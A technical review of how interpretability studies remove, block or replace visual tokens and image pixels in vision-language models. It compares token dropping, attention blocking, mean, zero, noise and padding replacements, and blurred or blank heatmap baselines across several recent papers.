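In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the visual tokens after the projector and before the language model. They tested the models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the image.

With all their tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 95% and 94% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy fell roughly linearly as tokens were removed, and was only about 3% lower with three-quarters gone. This implies losses of about 1% with a quarter gone and 2% with half gone. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemma-3-12B started at 96% and 94%, and both did slightly better with a quarter of their tokens gone. These gains could easily be chance, since the test set had 300 questions and each answer was worth a third of a point.

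*Seeing without Looking* fed the shortened list of vectors straight into the language model, but its supplement does not mention position IDs. Software normally numbers tokens consecutively when it is given no IDs, so the models probably received renumbered tokens. In Qwen3-VL, this could also have replaced the separate row and column IDs with a simple count. The numbering probably did little damage on POPE, since wrong positions hardly affect whether a model can name an object, but the same procedure could have given very different results on RefCOCO.

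Random dropping is also a poor test of whether a model used a particular object. With 75% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens dropped, the dog would keep four of its 16 tokens on average, and the chance of losing all 16 is about 1%. An object that covers only four tokens would lose all of them about a third of the time, but Lan and colleagues point out that neighbouring tokens may still contain traces of it.

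The small losses therefore show that information about objects is spread over many tokens, and that answering POPE's questions requires only some of it. The models did use the image. When the researchers replaced it with a black one, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, close to guessing.

### What attention blocking leaves open

Attention blocking prevents chosen tokens from attending to the object's visual tokens. Every token keeps its position in the sequence, so the method adds no artificial keys or values and does not change the distances between tokens. The experiments differ in which tokens they block from attending to the object and in which layers.

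| Tokens that cannot read the object | Layers | Paths that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | All | The other question tokens and later visual tokens can read the object, and the last token can read them |
| All tokens after the image | Some | Later visual tokens can read the object in every layer, and the question can read it directly in the remaining layers |
| All tokens after the image | All | Later visual tokens can read the object and pass information to the question |
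| Every token outside the object | All | None in the language model, although neighbouring tokens may already contain traces from the encoder |

Blocking attention is equivalent to removing the object's tokens and keeping the original position IDs only if every token outside the object is blocked from attending to them in all layers. The other versions leave indirect paths, so their results show how much the model depended on the particular connections that were blocked. A small effect can mean that the information reached the answer through one of the remaining paths.

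Neo and colleagues blocked only the last token of the prompt from attending to visual tokens. They used the 100 photographs and open questions from their mean-replacement experiment, in which the prompt ends with "It is a", so the last token was the "a" from which LLaVA-1.5 predicts the object's name. They blocked its access to different groups of visual tokens in windows of about ten layers, and then in all layers. The table shows the percentage of the original performance that remained.

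| Blocked visual tokens | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 82 |
| Object and one ring | 100 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 67 |
| Object and two rings | 100 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 91 | 68 |
| All except object and one ring | 88 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 82 |

Blocking the last token's access to the object and its neighbours had the largest single-window effect in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that information about the object flows directly to the last token in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking the last token's access to the rest of the picture had the largest effect in layers 1 to 10, which they interpret as an earlier stage that gathers context.

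Another experiment tested whether LLaVA-1.5 collects a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens, as earlier research on a different task had suggested. Preventing that row from attending to all other visual tokens did not change performance, whether the block covered any one window of layers or all layers. This rules out only one possible indirect path, since information could still travel through the other visual tokens or the words of the question.

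Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention from every token after the image to the object's tokens, in groups of four or six layers, in single layers and in all layers at once. In the LLaVA models, blocking attention in early and middle layers did the most damage, while blocking it in late layers did little. In InternVL-3.5, the largest drop came from the middle and later layers. Blocking the neighbouring tokens as well made the boxes even worse.

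LLaVA's most sensitive layers are earlier in this experiment than in Neo and colleagues'. Both findings could be right if information about the object reaches the question tokens first and the answer reaches the last token later. Hiding the object from the last token alone would not affect the earlier step. But the tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Blocking a group of layers had a larger effect than blocking one, particularly on classification, which stayed largely stable when a single layer lost access. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model accumulates information about the object over several layers. Blocking each layer separately can therefore have almost no effect even when blocking them together has a large one.

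### Comparing blocking with mean replacement

When Neo and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the object's tokens and one ring of neighbours in all layers, 67% of performance remained. When they replaced the same tokens with the average vector, 87% of the answers to the same kind of question became wrong, leaving 13% correct. The 67% figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, given about 100 questions, so chance cannot explain the gap.

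The difference of 54 points may overstate the harm done by the average vector. Blocking inserts nothing, but it also removes less information than mean replacement does. Suppose the question is "What is on the bed?" and the answer is a suitcase. While the last token is blocked, the word "bed" can still attend to the suitcase's tokens in layer 8, say, and the last token can attend to "bed" in layer 18. Visual tokens that follow the suitcase in row order can pass on information in the same way. Mean replacement removes the original vectors before the first layer, so none of these tokens can attend to them.

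The 67% therefore measures how well LLaVA-1.5 can name the object when the last position cannot attend directly to the object's tokens. The 13% measures how well it can do so when copies of the average replace the original vectors, leaving no part of the language model with access to the originals. Indirect paths must account for some of the 54-point difference, and spoofing may account for some, but these two results are not enough to separate their contributions.

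Neo and colleagues did not test removing the object and its ring while the remaining tokens kept their original IDs, though this would need only a small change to their code. If about 13% of the answers survived that too, the average vector would have added little harm overall, and indirect paths would explain the gap between the two experiments. If closer to 67% survived, most of the damage from mean replacement would come from the inserted vectors.

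### Hiding tokens from the text alone

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, stopped text tokens from attending to chosen visual tokens but let other visual tokens attend to them. Text before the image cannot attend to visual tokens anyway, so this is the same as stopping all tokens after the image from attending to the chosen tokens in every layer. The paper contrasts this with pruning, which also stops the other visual tokens from attending to the chosen ones.

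One experiment scored each visual token in LLaVA-1.5-7B by taking the highest attention that any text token gave it in each layer and averaging these values over the layers. Hiding the lowest-scoring 90% of visual tokens left performance stable on three benchmarks. Hiding the highest-scoring 10%, or about 58 tokens, cut accuracy at reading text in images by more than half.

The 58 visual tokens that the text could still attend to had themselves been able to attend to the hidden tokens before them, and may have contained some of their information. The hidden 90% of visual tokens were therefore not necessarily useless. Pruning them before the first layer would prevent this transfer of information and could do more harm.

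The hidden region's position also affects how much information can leak through other visual tokens. If the region is a 4-by-4 block in the top left corner of LLaVA-1.5's grid, 500 later visual tokens can attend to the whole block. If it is in the bottom right corner, no visual tokens come after it, and only the 60 tokens between its rows can attend to any part of it. Two equally important objects could therefore get different scores, with the lower one appearing more important because fewer visual tokens can pass on its information. Blocking every other token from attending to the region would avoid this bias.

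Liu, Choi and colleagues also developed a way to choose which tokens to hide. They noticed that tokens from relevant objects tend to attract strong attention in a few layers, whereas attention to irrelevant ones is spread more evenly across layers. Their method hides the tokens with the most even spread, and sets the number hidden according to the resulting change in the overall distribution of attention. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and from 85.4% to 88.7% on POPE. Hiding the same share of tokens at random gave 55.7% on RealWorldQA and slightly lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks, so the gain depended on which tokens were hidden.

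Box drawing also improved, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on RefCOCO and two related benchmarks rising from 86.6% to 88.9%. Unlike the collapses that followed renumbering, this result indicates that a model can still locate objects after losing direct access to many visual tokens, provided the positions stay correct.

These gains suggest one ordinary explanation for negative importance scores. If the text tokens were attending to a distracting patch of background, hiding that patch can make the correct answer more likely. Setting negative scores to zero before drawing a heatmap would discard this information, and averaging absolute values would make the distracting patch look like evidence for the answer.

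## Direct comparisons of zero, mean, noise and real-token replacements

Comparing attention blocking with mean replacement could not isolate the effect of the inserted vector, but a few studies do so by changing only the replacement value. Li and Janson's argument implies that two replacements that are independent of the image remove the same information, so any extra accuracy loss from one of them comes from spoofing.

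### Layer outputs in Qwen2.5-VL

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed models up by skipping visual-token computation in layers where it makes little difference. They compared four replacements for the skipped results in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Each layer of the language model has seven linear maps, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. The researchers overwrote the outputs of these maps at every image position and left the text positions alone. To compute the mean for map $m$ in layer $\ell$, they first averaged the map's outputs over the $T_n$ image positions of each example $n$, then averaged the results over all $N$ examples:

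$$\bar{a}_n = \frac{1}{T_n}\sum_{i=1}^{T_n} a_{n,i}, \qquad \mu_{\ell,m} = \frac{\bar{a}_1 + \dots + \bar{a}_N}{N}.$$

Here $a_{n,i}$ is the map's output at the $i$-th image position of example $n$. The formula weights each example equally, however many tokens it has. Suppose one image has 100 tokens whose outputs average 1 in some coordinate, and another has 300 tokens whose outputs average 3. The formula gives 2, while pooling all 400 tokens would give 2.5.

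The alternatives were zeros, Gaussian noise scaled separately for each coordinate, and the stored activation of one randomly chosen real visual token.

None of these replacements erases the visual tokens themselves, which stay in the residual stream. After mean replacement in layers 0 to $L$, the token at position $i$ is

$$h_i = e_i + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \left(\mu_{\ell,\text{O}} + \mu_{\ell,\text{down}}\right),$$

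where $e_i$ is the original visual token and the two means stand in for the final outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Every visual token receives the same addition. With zeros, the sum vanishes and the token reaches the next layer unchanged. In the replaced layers, text tokens can learn nothing specific to the image, but later layers can still read it.

The researchers replaced layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, measuring accuracy at each step on What's Up, POPE and ScienceQA (school science questions with images). For each benchmark, they used 100 examples to compute the mean and a separate 100 to measure accuracy.

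The mean preserved accuracy best through the early layers. Zeros and noise reduced accuracy more as soon as replacement began, especially on ScienceQA. The real token's activation was competitive with the mean in some layers, but its results were less stable and depended on which token the researchers drew.

The extra damage from zeros compared with the mean must be spoofing, and attention is one likely cause. Zeros replace the key map's entire output, including its bias, so every image position gets a logit of 0 from every text query. Hundreds of these positions can take a large share of the attention while adding nothing to the attention output. Noise, by contrast, accumulates in each visual token, and if the draws are independent, it grows with the square root of the number of replaced layers.

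The replacement value affects which layers appear important. Using the mean, Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that early and late layers do little processing specific to individual visual tokens, and that most of it happens in the layers between, roughly 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With zeros, the first layers would have looked more important, at least on ScienceQA. The mean result is better evidence about the first layers, because one harmless replacement is enough to show that the model doesn't need their image-specific output. The comparison of all four values always started from the first layer, so only the mean replacement supports the finding about late layers.

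*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) found a similar dependence in BLIP, an older vision-language model. Corrupting images with Gaussian noise made the later feed-forward layers look important, while swapping in semantically paired images made the middle ones look important.

Estimating the mean takes little data. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 1, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples and found a similar overall pattern across layers, with no consistent improvement from larger sets. Even one example provides an average over all its visual tokens, which may explain why a one-example mean works better than a single real token. Neo and colleagues averaged over 50,000 images, which may be far more than necessary, although their vector replaces tokens at the input instead of layer outputs.

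One hundred questions is a small sample for measuring accuracy, so small differences between the four replacement values could be chance. On ScienceQA, the researchers selected early and late layers with a tolerance of 1% on the validation questions, but replacing both groups together lowered accuracy on 2,017 test questions from 75.2% to 65.3%, a relative loss of 13%. Some of this loss may come from combining groups that they had tested separately.

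The experiment does not produce a map of the image, because the researchers replaced the outputs at all image positions at once. "Best" also means the least accuracy lost, which is the right standard for skipping computation but not for ranking regions. The following invented scores show why:

| Region | Information loss | Spoofing with value A | Score with A | Spoofing with value B | Score with B |
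|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Value A does less damage than value B on average, but it wrongly ranks Q above P. Value B ranks them correctly because its spoofing is the same in both regions.

### Replacing the whole image

Zeros came out ahead in a comparison with a different aim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, wanted to reduce hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the image. They ran LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with the image's features and once with a replacement, and compared the log-probability of each candidate word $w$:

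$$\Delta_t(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image}) - \log P(w \mid \text{replacement}).$$

A value near zero suggests that the word comes from language habits instead of the image. Their method penalises such words.

On MMHal-Bench, where a language model grades answers to open questions, replacing visual tokens with zeros scored 3.55, a learned "null" vector 3.48, shuffled visual tokens 3.22 and Gaussian noise 3.15. Ordinary sampling without the method scored 1.54. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gap of 0.07 between zeros and the null vector is too small to show which is better.

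The low score for shuffled tokens makes sense because shuffling leaves most information about objects in place. Zhao and colleagues chose zeros partly to get the greatest possible contrast between the two runs, while Chowdhury and colleagues wanted as little change as possible. Both results can therefore be right, but neither shows which value would give the most faithful heatmap.

The null vector resembles the learned constant in Li and Janson's theory. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 100 images to represent "no visual input", whereas Li and Janson trained theirs to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* also found an advantage for learned vectors in prompts without an image.

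This 2026 paper tested zeros, repeated whitespace vectors, random vectors and blank images in the empty visual slots, and none reproduced the gains from its trained embeddings.

Other conclusions depend less on the replacement. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B a corrupted image, then copied in the text tokens' activations from a run on the original image. If the model then answered correctly, the text positions already held the information it needed. The share of correct answers on spatial relations was 94.9% with noise, 95.1% with a black image and 94.7% with a white one. On recognition, it was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with either plain colour. The general conclusion holds for all three corruptions, but the recognition figure depends on whether the corrupted image is noise or a plain colour.

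### Replacing "visual thought" tokens

Some models generate extra "visual thought" tokens while reasoning about an image, and attend to them when writing their answer. These tokens are separate from the image patches, which the model receives beforehand. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) proposed the Token Replacement Test to check whether models use the content of these tokens. The test replaces the tokens just before the model uses them and keeps the prompt, the image features and the number of tokens the same.

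They tested three existing systems: Mirage, Mull-Tokens and CoVT. They also trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to generate tokens describing depth, either as continuous vectors or as discrete codes from a fixed list. "Matched random" vectors imitate the distribution of the model's own thought tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means there is no result.

| System and task | Own tokens | First token repeated | Zeros | Random | Matched random | Correct content |
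|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, spatial planning | 76.25 | 75.75 | 51.50 | 74.75 | 76.25 | 75.00 |
| Mull-Tokens, BLINK | 63.71 | 63.71 | 63.43 | 63.86 | 63.29 | – |
| CoVT, CV-Bench 2D | 76.26 | 76.26 | 58.97 | 21.39 | 74.65 | – |
| LLaVA-13B, continuous depth | 74.46 | 74.46 | – | 72.58 | – | 74.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, continuous depth | 68.55 | 68.01 | – | 67.20 | – | 67.74 |
| LLaVA-13B, discrete depth | 77.69 | – | 73.66 | 68.82 | – | 78.76 |
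| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, discrete depth | 71.24 | – | 58.87 | 51.34 | – | 80.64 |

For discrete codes, the "zeros" column gives the result with one constant code. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the three existing systems, because their tasks and baselines differ.

Replacing CoVT's thought tokens with ordinary random vectors lowers accuracy by 55 points, but matched random vectors lower it by only 1.6. A researcher who used only the ordinary vectors would conclude that CoVT depends heavily on its thought tokens. If the matched vectors contain nothing about the particular image, lost content can explain at most 1.6 points of the larger fall, and the rest is spoofing. Accuracy as low as 21% also suggests that the ordinary random vectors often prevented a usable answer.

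In Mirage, the order is reversed. Zeros lowered the spatial planning score by 25 points and random vectors by only 1.5. Mull-Tokens gave almost the same accuracy with every replacement. The least harmful value in one system can therefore be very harmful in another, even when the tokens serve a similar purpose.

Mirage's results on depth questions need more caution. Replacing tokens with zeros lowered its accuracy from 26.1% to 8.1%, but 26.1% is also the average expected from guessing which of three, four or five points was closest to the camera. Answers without a readable label counted as wrong, so the zeros may have disrupted the answer format without removing any useful depth information.

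The discrete codes behaved differently from the continuous vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a constant code lowered accuracy to 58.87%, the same score as a version trained without depth tokens. Random codes lowered it by another 7.5 points, probably because they gave the model wrong depth information. Correct codes raised it to 80.64%. All three replacements support the conclusion that this model uses the codes' content.

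When random vectors replaced its continuous depth tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 86% of its gain over the version without depth tokens. LLaVA-13B scored lower with depth tokens (74.46%) than without them (76.68%), so it had no gain to retain. The identical scores after repeating the first token could mean either that the model ignores differences between its thought tokens or that the tokens were already nearly identical.

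These experiments don't measure how a model uses image patches, because the patches stayed available throughout and the model could often get the same information from them. Testing more than one replacement, including noise that matches the real vectors, is still useful for image regions.

### The padding embedding

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Intermediate States*, replaced visual tokens with the language model's padding embedding, the vector for a token that software uses to fill out short sequences. They measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

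$$\text{JSD}(M \parallel N) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(M \parallel Q) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(N \parallel Q), \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + N),$$

where $M$ and $N$ are the distributions before and after the replacement and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

Yang and colleagues replaced one token at a time with the padding embedding, which barely changed the output. Most divergences were between 0.000001 and 0.00001. For a yes/no answer with a probability of 0.90, the larger figure corresponds to a change of about 0.003. The result is not evidence about removing tokens, although Yang and colleagues describe the test that way.

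They then split the measurement into two steps. First, they gave the model only a 3-by-3 block of visual tokens and replaced the one in the middle. Next, they gave it the whole image and replaced all nine tokens of the block. The final score for the middle token is

$$\text{JSD}_{\text{final}} = \text{JSD}_{\text{region}} + 16\,\text{JSD}_{\text{global}}.$$

In one photograph of food, a single token raised the logit for "Soup" by 3.48 within its block, but the whole block raised it by only 0.30 within the full image, presumably because tokens outside the block also showed soup.

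The researchers scored 6,400 patches from 100 images and found that patches receiving less attention from text did not score lower. They concluded that attention is a poor guide to which tokens are redundant.

This conclusion might not hold for other replacement values, because they tried only one. Language models normally ignore padding, so they may not have learned a stable meaning for its vector. Text vectors also have much smaller norms than visual tokens in LLaVA models, and the padding embedding may too. If the resulting spoofing varies from patch to patch, it could hide a real relationship between attention and information. The factor of 16 could also change the ranking, since it sets how much the block counts relative to the token.

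The pruning method that Yang and colleagues built on these scores performed well, but this is only weak support for the replacement because the method also used other tests, including whether the model could recognise anything in a token shown alone. For LLaVA-NeXT, dropping the divergence test lowered the share of performance retained from 91.3% to 90.6%, while dropping the recognition test lowered it to 84.9%.

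### Average keys and values

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the image information that text tokens read in individual attention heads. They rejected zeros as arbitrary and unlike real image tokens. Instead, they used the average keys and values of image tokens from 100 COCO images, computed separately for each layer and head.

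In a model with a fixed grid, such as LLaVA-1.5, averaging these matrices gives each position its own mean. Averaging keys before or after the rotary embedding then makes no difference, because the same rotation $R_m$ applies to every key at position $m$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_m k_n = R_m\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} k_n\right).$$

The task was to name the main object in a photograph. Ablating one head at a time had little effect. In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the score for the right answer. The researchers therefore ablated a random 75% of heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each image, and fitted a linear model,

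$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b,$$

where each entry of $x$ is 1 for an intact head and 0 for an ablated one. The coefficient in $\theta$ for a head is its estimated contribution to the answer's score.

This design can detect redundant evidence that single ablations miss. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, ablating one alone changes nothing, so both appear useless. When each head is instead left intact with probability 0.25, the answer is always right if the first head is intact and right a quarter of the time if it is not, so the linear model gives each head a coefficient of 0.75. The same reasoning applies to a photograph of two dogs, either of which would support the answer "Yes".

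Kim and colleagues used the same method on image tokens in LLaVA models, again ablating 75% at a time, to map how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. Only some of the main object's tokens and a few background tokens contributed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contributions correlated with attention weights at 0.70, whereas Yang and colleagues found a flat relationship. The replacement value could explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models and questions, and calculated attention differently.

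Kim and colleagues found that image information also flows directly to the tokens of the word "ASSISTANT", just before the answer. This helps explain why Neo and colleagues could block the last token from attending to the object without losing most answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, allowing only the "ASSISTANT" tokens and the final token to attend to the image, using the heads that mattered most, preserved 97.7% of the answer's score.

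The finding that important heads sit mainly in the middle and later layers agrees with Neo and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment, so it probably does not depend on the average keys and values. The token map lacks support from a second method. Background tokens could appear important only because the average vectors are more disruptive at their positions. Repeating the 10,000 runs with zeros or with keys and values from another image would test this.

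### Ranking image regions with several values

No published study appears to rank image regions under several embedding-level replacements. Neo and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues compared parts of an image, but each used only one replacement value. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, zero and noise images as baselines for heatmaps, but it changed pixels instead of visual tokens.

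The missing experiment would take much less computation than head attribution. For the 36 blocks of LLaVA-1.5's grid, zeros and the mean would each need 36 runs per image. Noise and real tokens, with ten draws per block, would each need 360. With one run on the intact image, the total would be 793, less than a tenth of the 10,000 runs that Kim and colleagues used per image. Rank correlations between the four resulting maps would measure how much the choice of replacement value changes which regions appear important.

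## Heatmap studies with blurred, blank and noisy pixels

Many heatmap methods blur, blank or add noise to the pixels of a region instead of editing its visual tokens. The vision encoder then processes the replacement as part of the image, which research on image classifiers shows can cause serious problems.

### Black patches in image classifiers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared two networks that classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches as CLIP's encoder does. The researchers used 10,000 images, each with 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed patches by painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping them from the input sequence for ViT-S.

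With half of each image black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Depending on which patches were black, it classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least salient patches first, so the black squares themselves probably caused much of the change. With a quarter of the image black, the new predictions were barely related to the original class. ViT-S kept most of its predictions, and when one changed, the new class was usually related, such as sea slug for flatworm.

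This comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. The black patches harmed it much less than ResNet-50, and dropping the patches instead reduced the harm further. Part of the improvement therefore came from the transformer design, which is mildly reassuring for vision-language models with transformer encoders.

The researchers then tested LIME, which turns image regions off at random, here 1,000 times per image, and fits a linear model to the results. Each region's weight in the linear model is its importance. They made LIME explanations with eight colours in place of the missing regions and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly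 more than random ones would. For example, two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05.

For ViT-S with dropped patches, the explanations always agreed, but only because dropping patches involves no replacement colour. This agreement doesn't show that an explanation is right.

A bad replacement can spoil both a heatmap and the test meant to reveal the heatmap's flaws. Jain and colleagues tested explanations by removing the top-ranked patches and counting how many predictions changed. ResNet-50's predictions changed at roughly the same rate whether the ranking came from its own LIME explanation, from those of two other networks, or was random. When patches were dropped from ViT-S's input, its predictions changed fastest with the ranking from its own explanation.

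Replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur caused less bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred image. Their blur averaged over a window 21 pixels wide. It would smear the outline of the 56-pixel-wide dog from the earlier examples and erase a thin collar, but leave a dog-sized patch of roughly the right colour.

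### Why dropping patches is harder in a vision-language model

ViT-S adds position information to each patch before the researchers drop any, so the remaining patches keep their original positions. In a vision-language model, unlike in a classifier, the language model then assigns position IDs to the shortened sequence.

Removing patches also causes problems in other designs. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing a single patch would leave an incomplete block for the 2 by 2 merging. Cambrian, another vision-language model, combines four encoders, one of which is a convolutional network that needs a complete image.

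Dropping patches also does not work with heatmap methods that fade regions gradually. These methods learn a mask with values between 0 and 1, but a patch is either in the sequence or not. Jain and colleagues tried a learned mask but could use it only on ResNet-50 with black as the replacement, and it did no better than a random ranking in the patch-removal test.

### How to optimise a heatmap for an open-ended answer

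In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues adapt iGOS++, a learned-mask method, to answers of any length. They first record the model's answer to a question about the intact image $I$. They then make a baseline image $\tilde I$ that should contain no useful visual information. By default, it is a fully blurred copy of $I$.

The next step picks the parts of the answer that depend on the image. For each token $a_t$ of the answer, the researchers calculate a log-likelihood ratio,

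$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}; I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}; \tilde I, Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $a_{<t}$ is the part of the original answer before token $t$. This is the importance score from the first section, with the whole image as the region and a separate value for each token. Suppose the answer is "The ears of the dog are erect". If blurring lowers the probability of "erect" from 0.90 to 0.30, its ratio is 1.10. If the probability of "are" falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, its ratio is 0.01.

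The method keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer, which often determines the structure of the sentence. The threshold also leaves out the later parts of names. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 attributed a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and once the answer contained the start of "Leonardo", the rest of the name was predictable without the picture. The score $f$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the selected tokens.

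A mask $M$ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 and mixes the two images:

$$I_M = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot \tilde I,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the photograph and 120 in the blurred copy, a mask value of 0.25 gives $0.25 \times 200 + 0.75 \times 120 = 140$. With a black baseline, the same mask value would give 50. The baseline therefore affects every partly masked pixel as well as the ones that disappear completely.

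The best mask makes this total as small as possible:

$$f(I_M) - f(I_{1-M}) + g(M).$$

Here $I_{1-M}$ is the same mixture with the photograph and the baseline swapped. The first term is low if the answer becomes unlikely when the baseline replaces the important pixels. The second term lowers the total if the answer is likely when only those pixels are shown against the baseline. Low values of $M$ therefore mark the important pixels. The function $g$ favours small, smooth regions. Early in the optimisation, it also includes an extra term that makes a good solution easier to find.

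Xing and colleagues apply the mask to the image before any resizing, tiling or encoding, so in a model that uses both tiles and a thumbnail, the masked region disappears from both.

### Deletion and insertion scores

To judge a heatmap, Xing and colleagues rank the pixels by importance and make two series of pictures. One starts with the photograph and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the baseline, a few more at each step. The other starts with the baseline image and restores the same pixels in the same order. The researchers score each picture and rescale the results so that the photograph gets 1 and the baseline gets 0:

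$$r = \frac{f - f_{\text{baseline}}}{f_{\text{photograph}} - f_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The deletion score is the area under the curve of $r$ as pixels are removed, and lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as they are restored, and higher is better. Suppose $r$ is 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels removed. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.30. If $r$ is 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 with the same percentages restored, the insertion score is about 0.78.

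The rescaling becomes unreliable when the answer is almost as likely with the baseline as with the photograph. If the two log-probabilities differ by only 0.1, a chance fluctuation of 0.05 moves the curve by half its height. Xing and colleagues note their optimisation may not work well in such cases either, and they exclude questions whose answers hardly depend on the image.

### Blur, noise and blank images in LLaVA-1.5

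Xing and colleagues compared three baseline images in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on three benchmarks. MMVP has questions about images that CLIP fails to tell apart, MMStar has questions that most models cannot answer without the image, and CV-Bench tests visual skills. All three are multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the options so that the model answered in its own words. Each cell gives the deletion score and then the insertion score.

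| Baseline | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| Random noise | 0.381 / 0.696 | 0.295 / 0.838 | 0.392 / 0.884 |
| Blank (all zeros) | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.403 / 0.837 |

Blur had the highest insertion scores on every benchmark, 0.08 to 0.12 above noise and 0.13 to 0.17 above a blank image. The deletion scores were much closer. Blur did better than noise by 0.015 on MMVP and 0.003 on MMStar, but noise did slightly better on CV-Bench. The researchers concluded that blur gives the best balance because it disturbs the image's appearance least.

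The paper does not specify whether each heatmap was scored on the same type of replacement image used to make it. If all three were scored on a blurred image, the heatmap made with blur would have had an advantage. It was optimised to find pixels that make the answer likely on a blurred image, and the insertion score would have measured how likely the answer became as those pixels were restored to one. The other two heatmaps were optimised on noisy or black images, so they would have been tested under conditions they were not designed for.

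If the scoring image did change, each row comes from a different test. On a blurred picture, the dog's restored ears sit on a dog-shaped blob in the right setting, while on a black canvas nothing surrounds them. The same heatmap could therefore get a higher insertion score on blur than on black. This explanation fits the small differences in deletion scores somewhat better, because most of the photograph remains in the early steps of that test. Neither version of the experiment shows that blur finds the regions the model actually used.

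Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring every map on every baseline. The following insertion scores are invented:

| Map made with | Scored with blur | Scored with noise | Scored with blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Blank | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Each map scores highest when tested with the baseline used to make it, and the blur-made map tested with blur has the highest score overall. But when the test uses a blank image, the noise-made map scores slightly higher than the blur-made map (0.64 versus 0.62), a result that would not appear in a study that reported only matching baselines.

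The same circularity affects comparisons between methods. On MMVP, Grad-CAM, an older method that uses gradients, had a deletion score of 0.679 and an insertion score of 0.441, while the optimised heatmap scored 0.366 and 0.811. But the optimised heatmap comes almost entirely from a search for pixels that do well on these tests, and Grad-CAM does no such search. Some methods still come close without a mask search. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which accumulates gradients across internal layers, scored 0.401 and 0.805 on the same questions.

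Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the search with TRACE, a method introduced in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. TRACE samples sets of image regions, places each set on a baseline image and measures how strongly the model still gives the answer. It then samples regions from the best sets more often in the next round. In one example where a model wrongly answered "yes", starting the ranking from TRACE's set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

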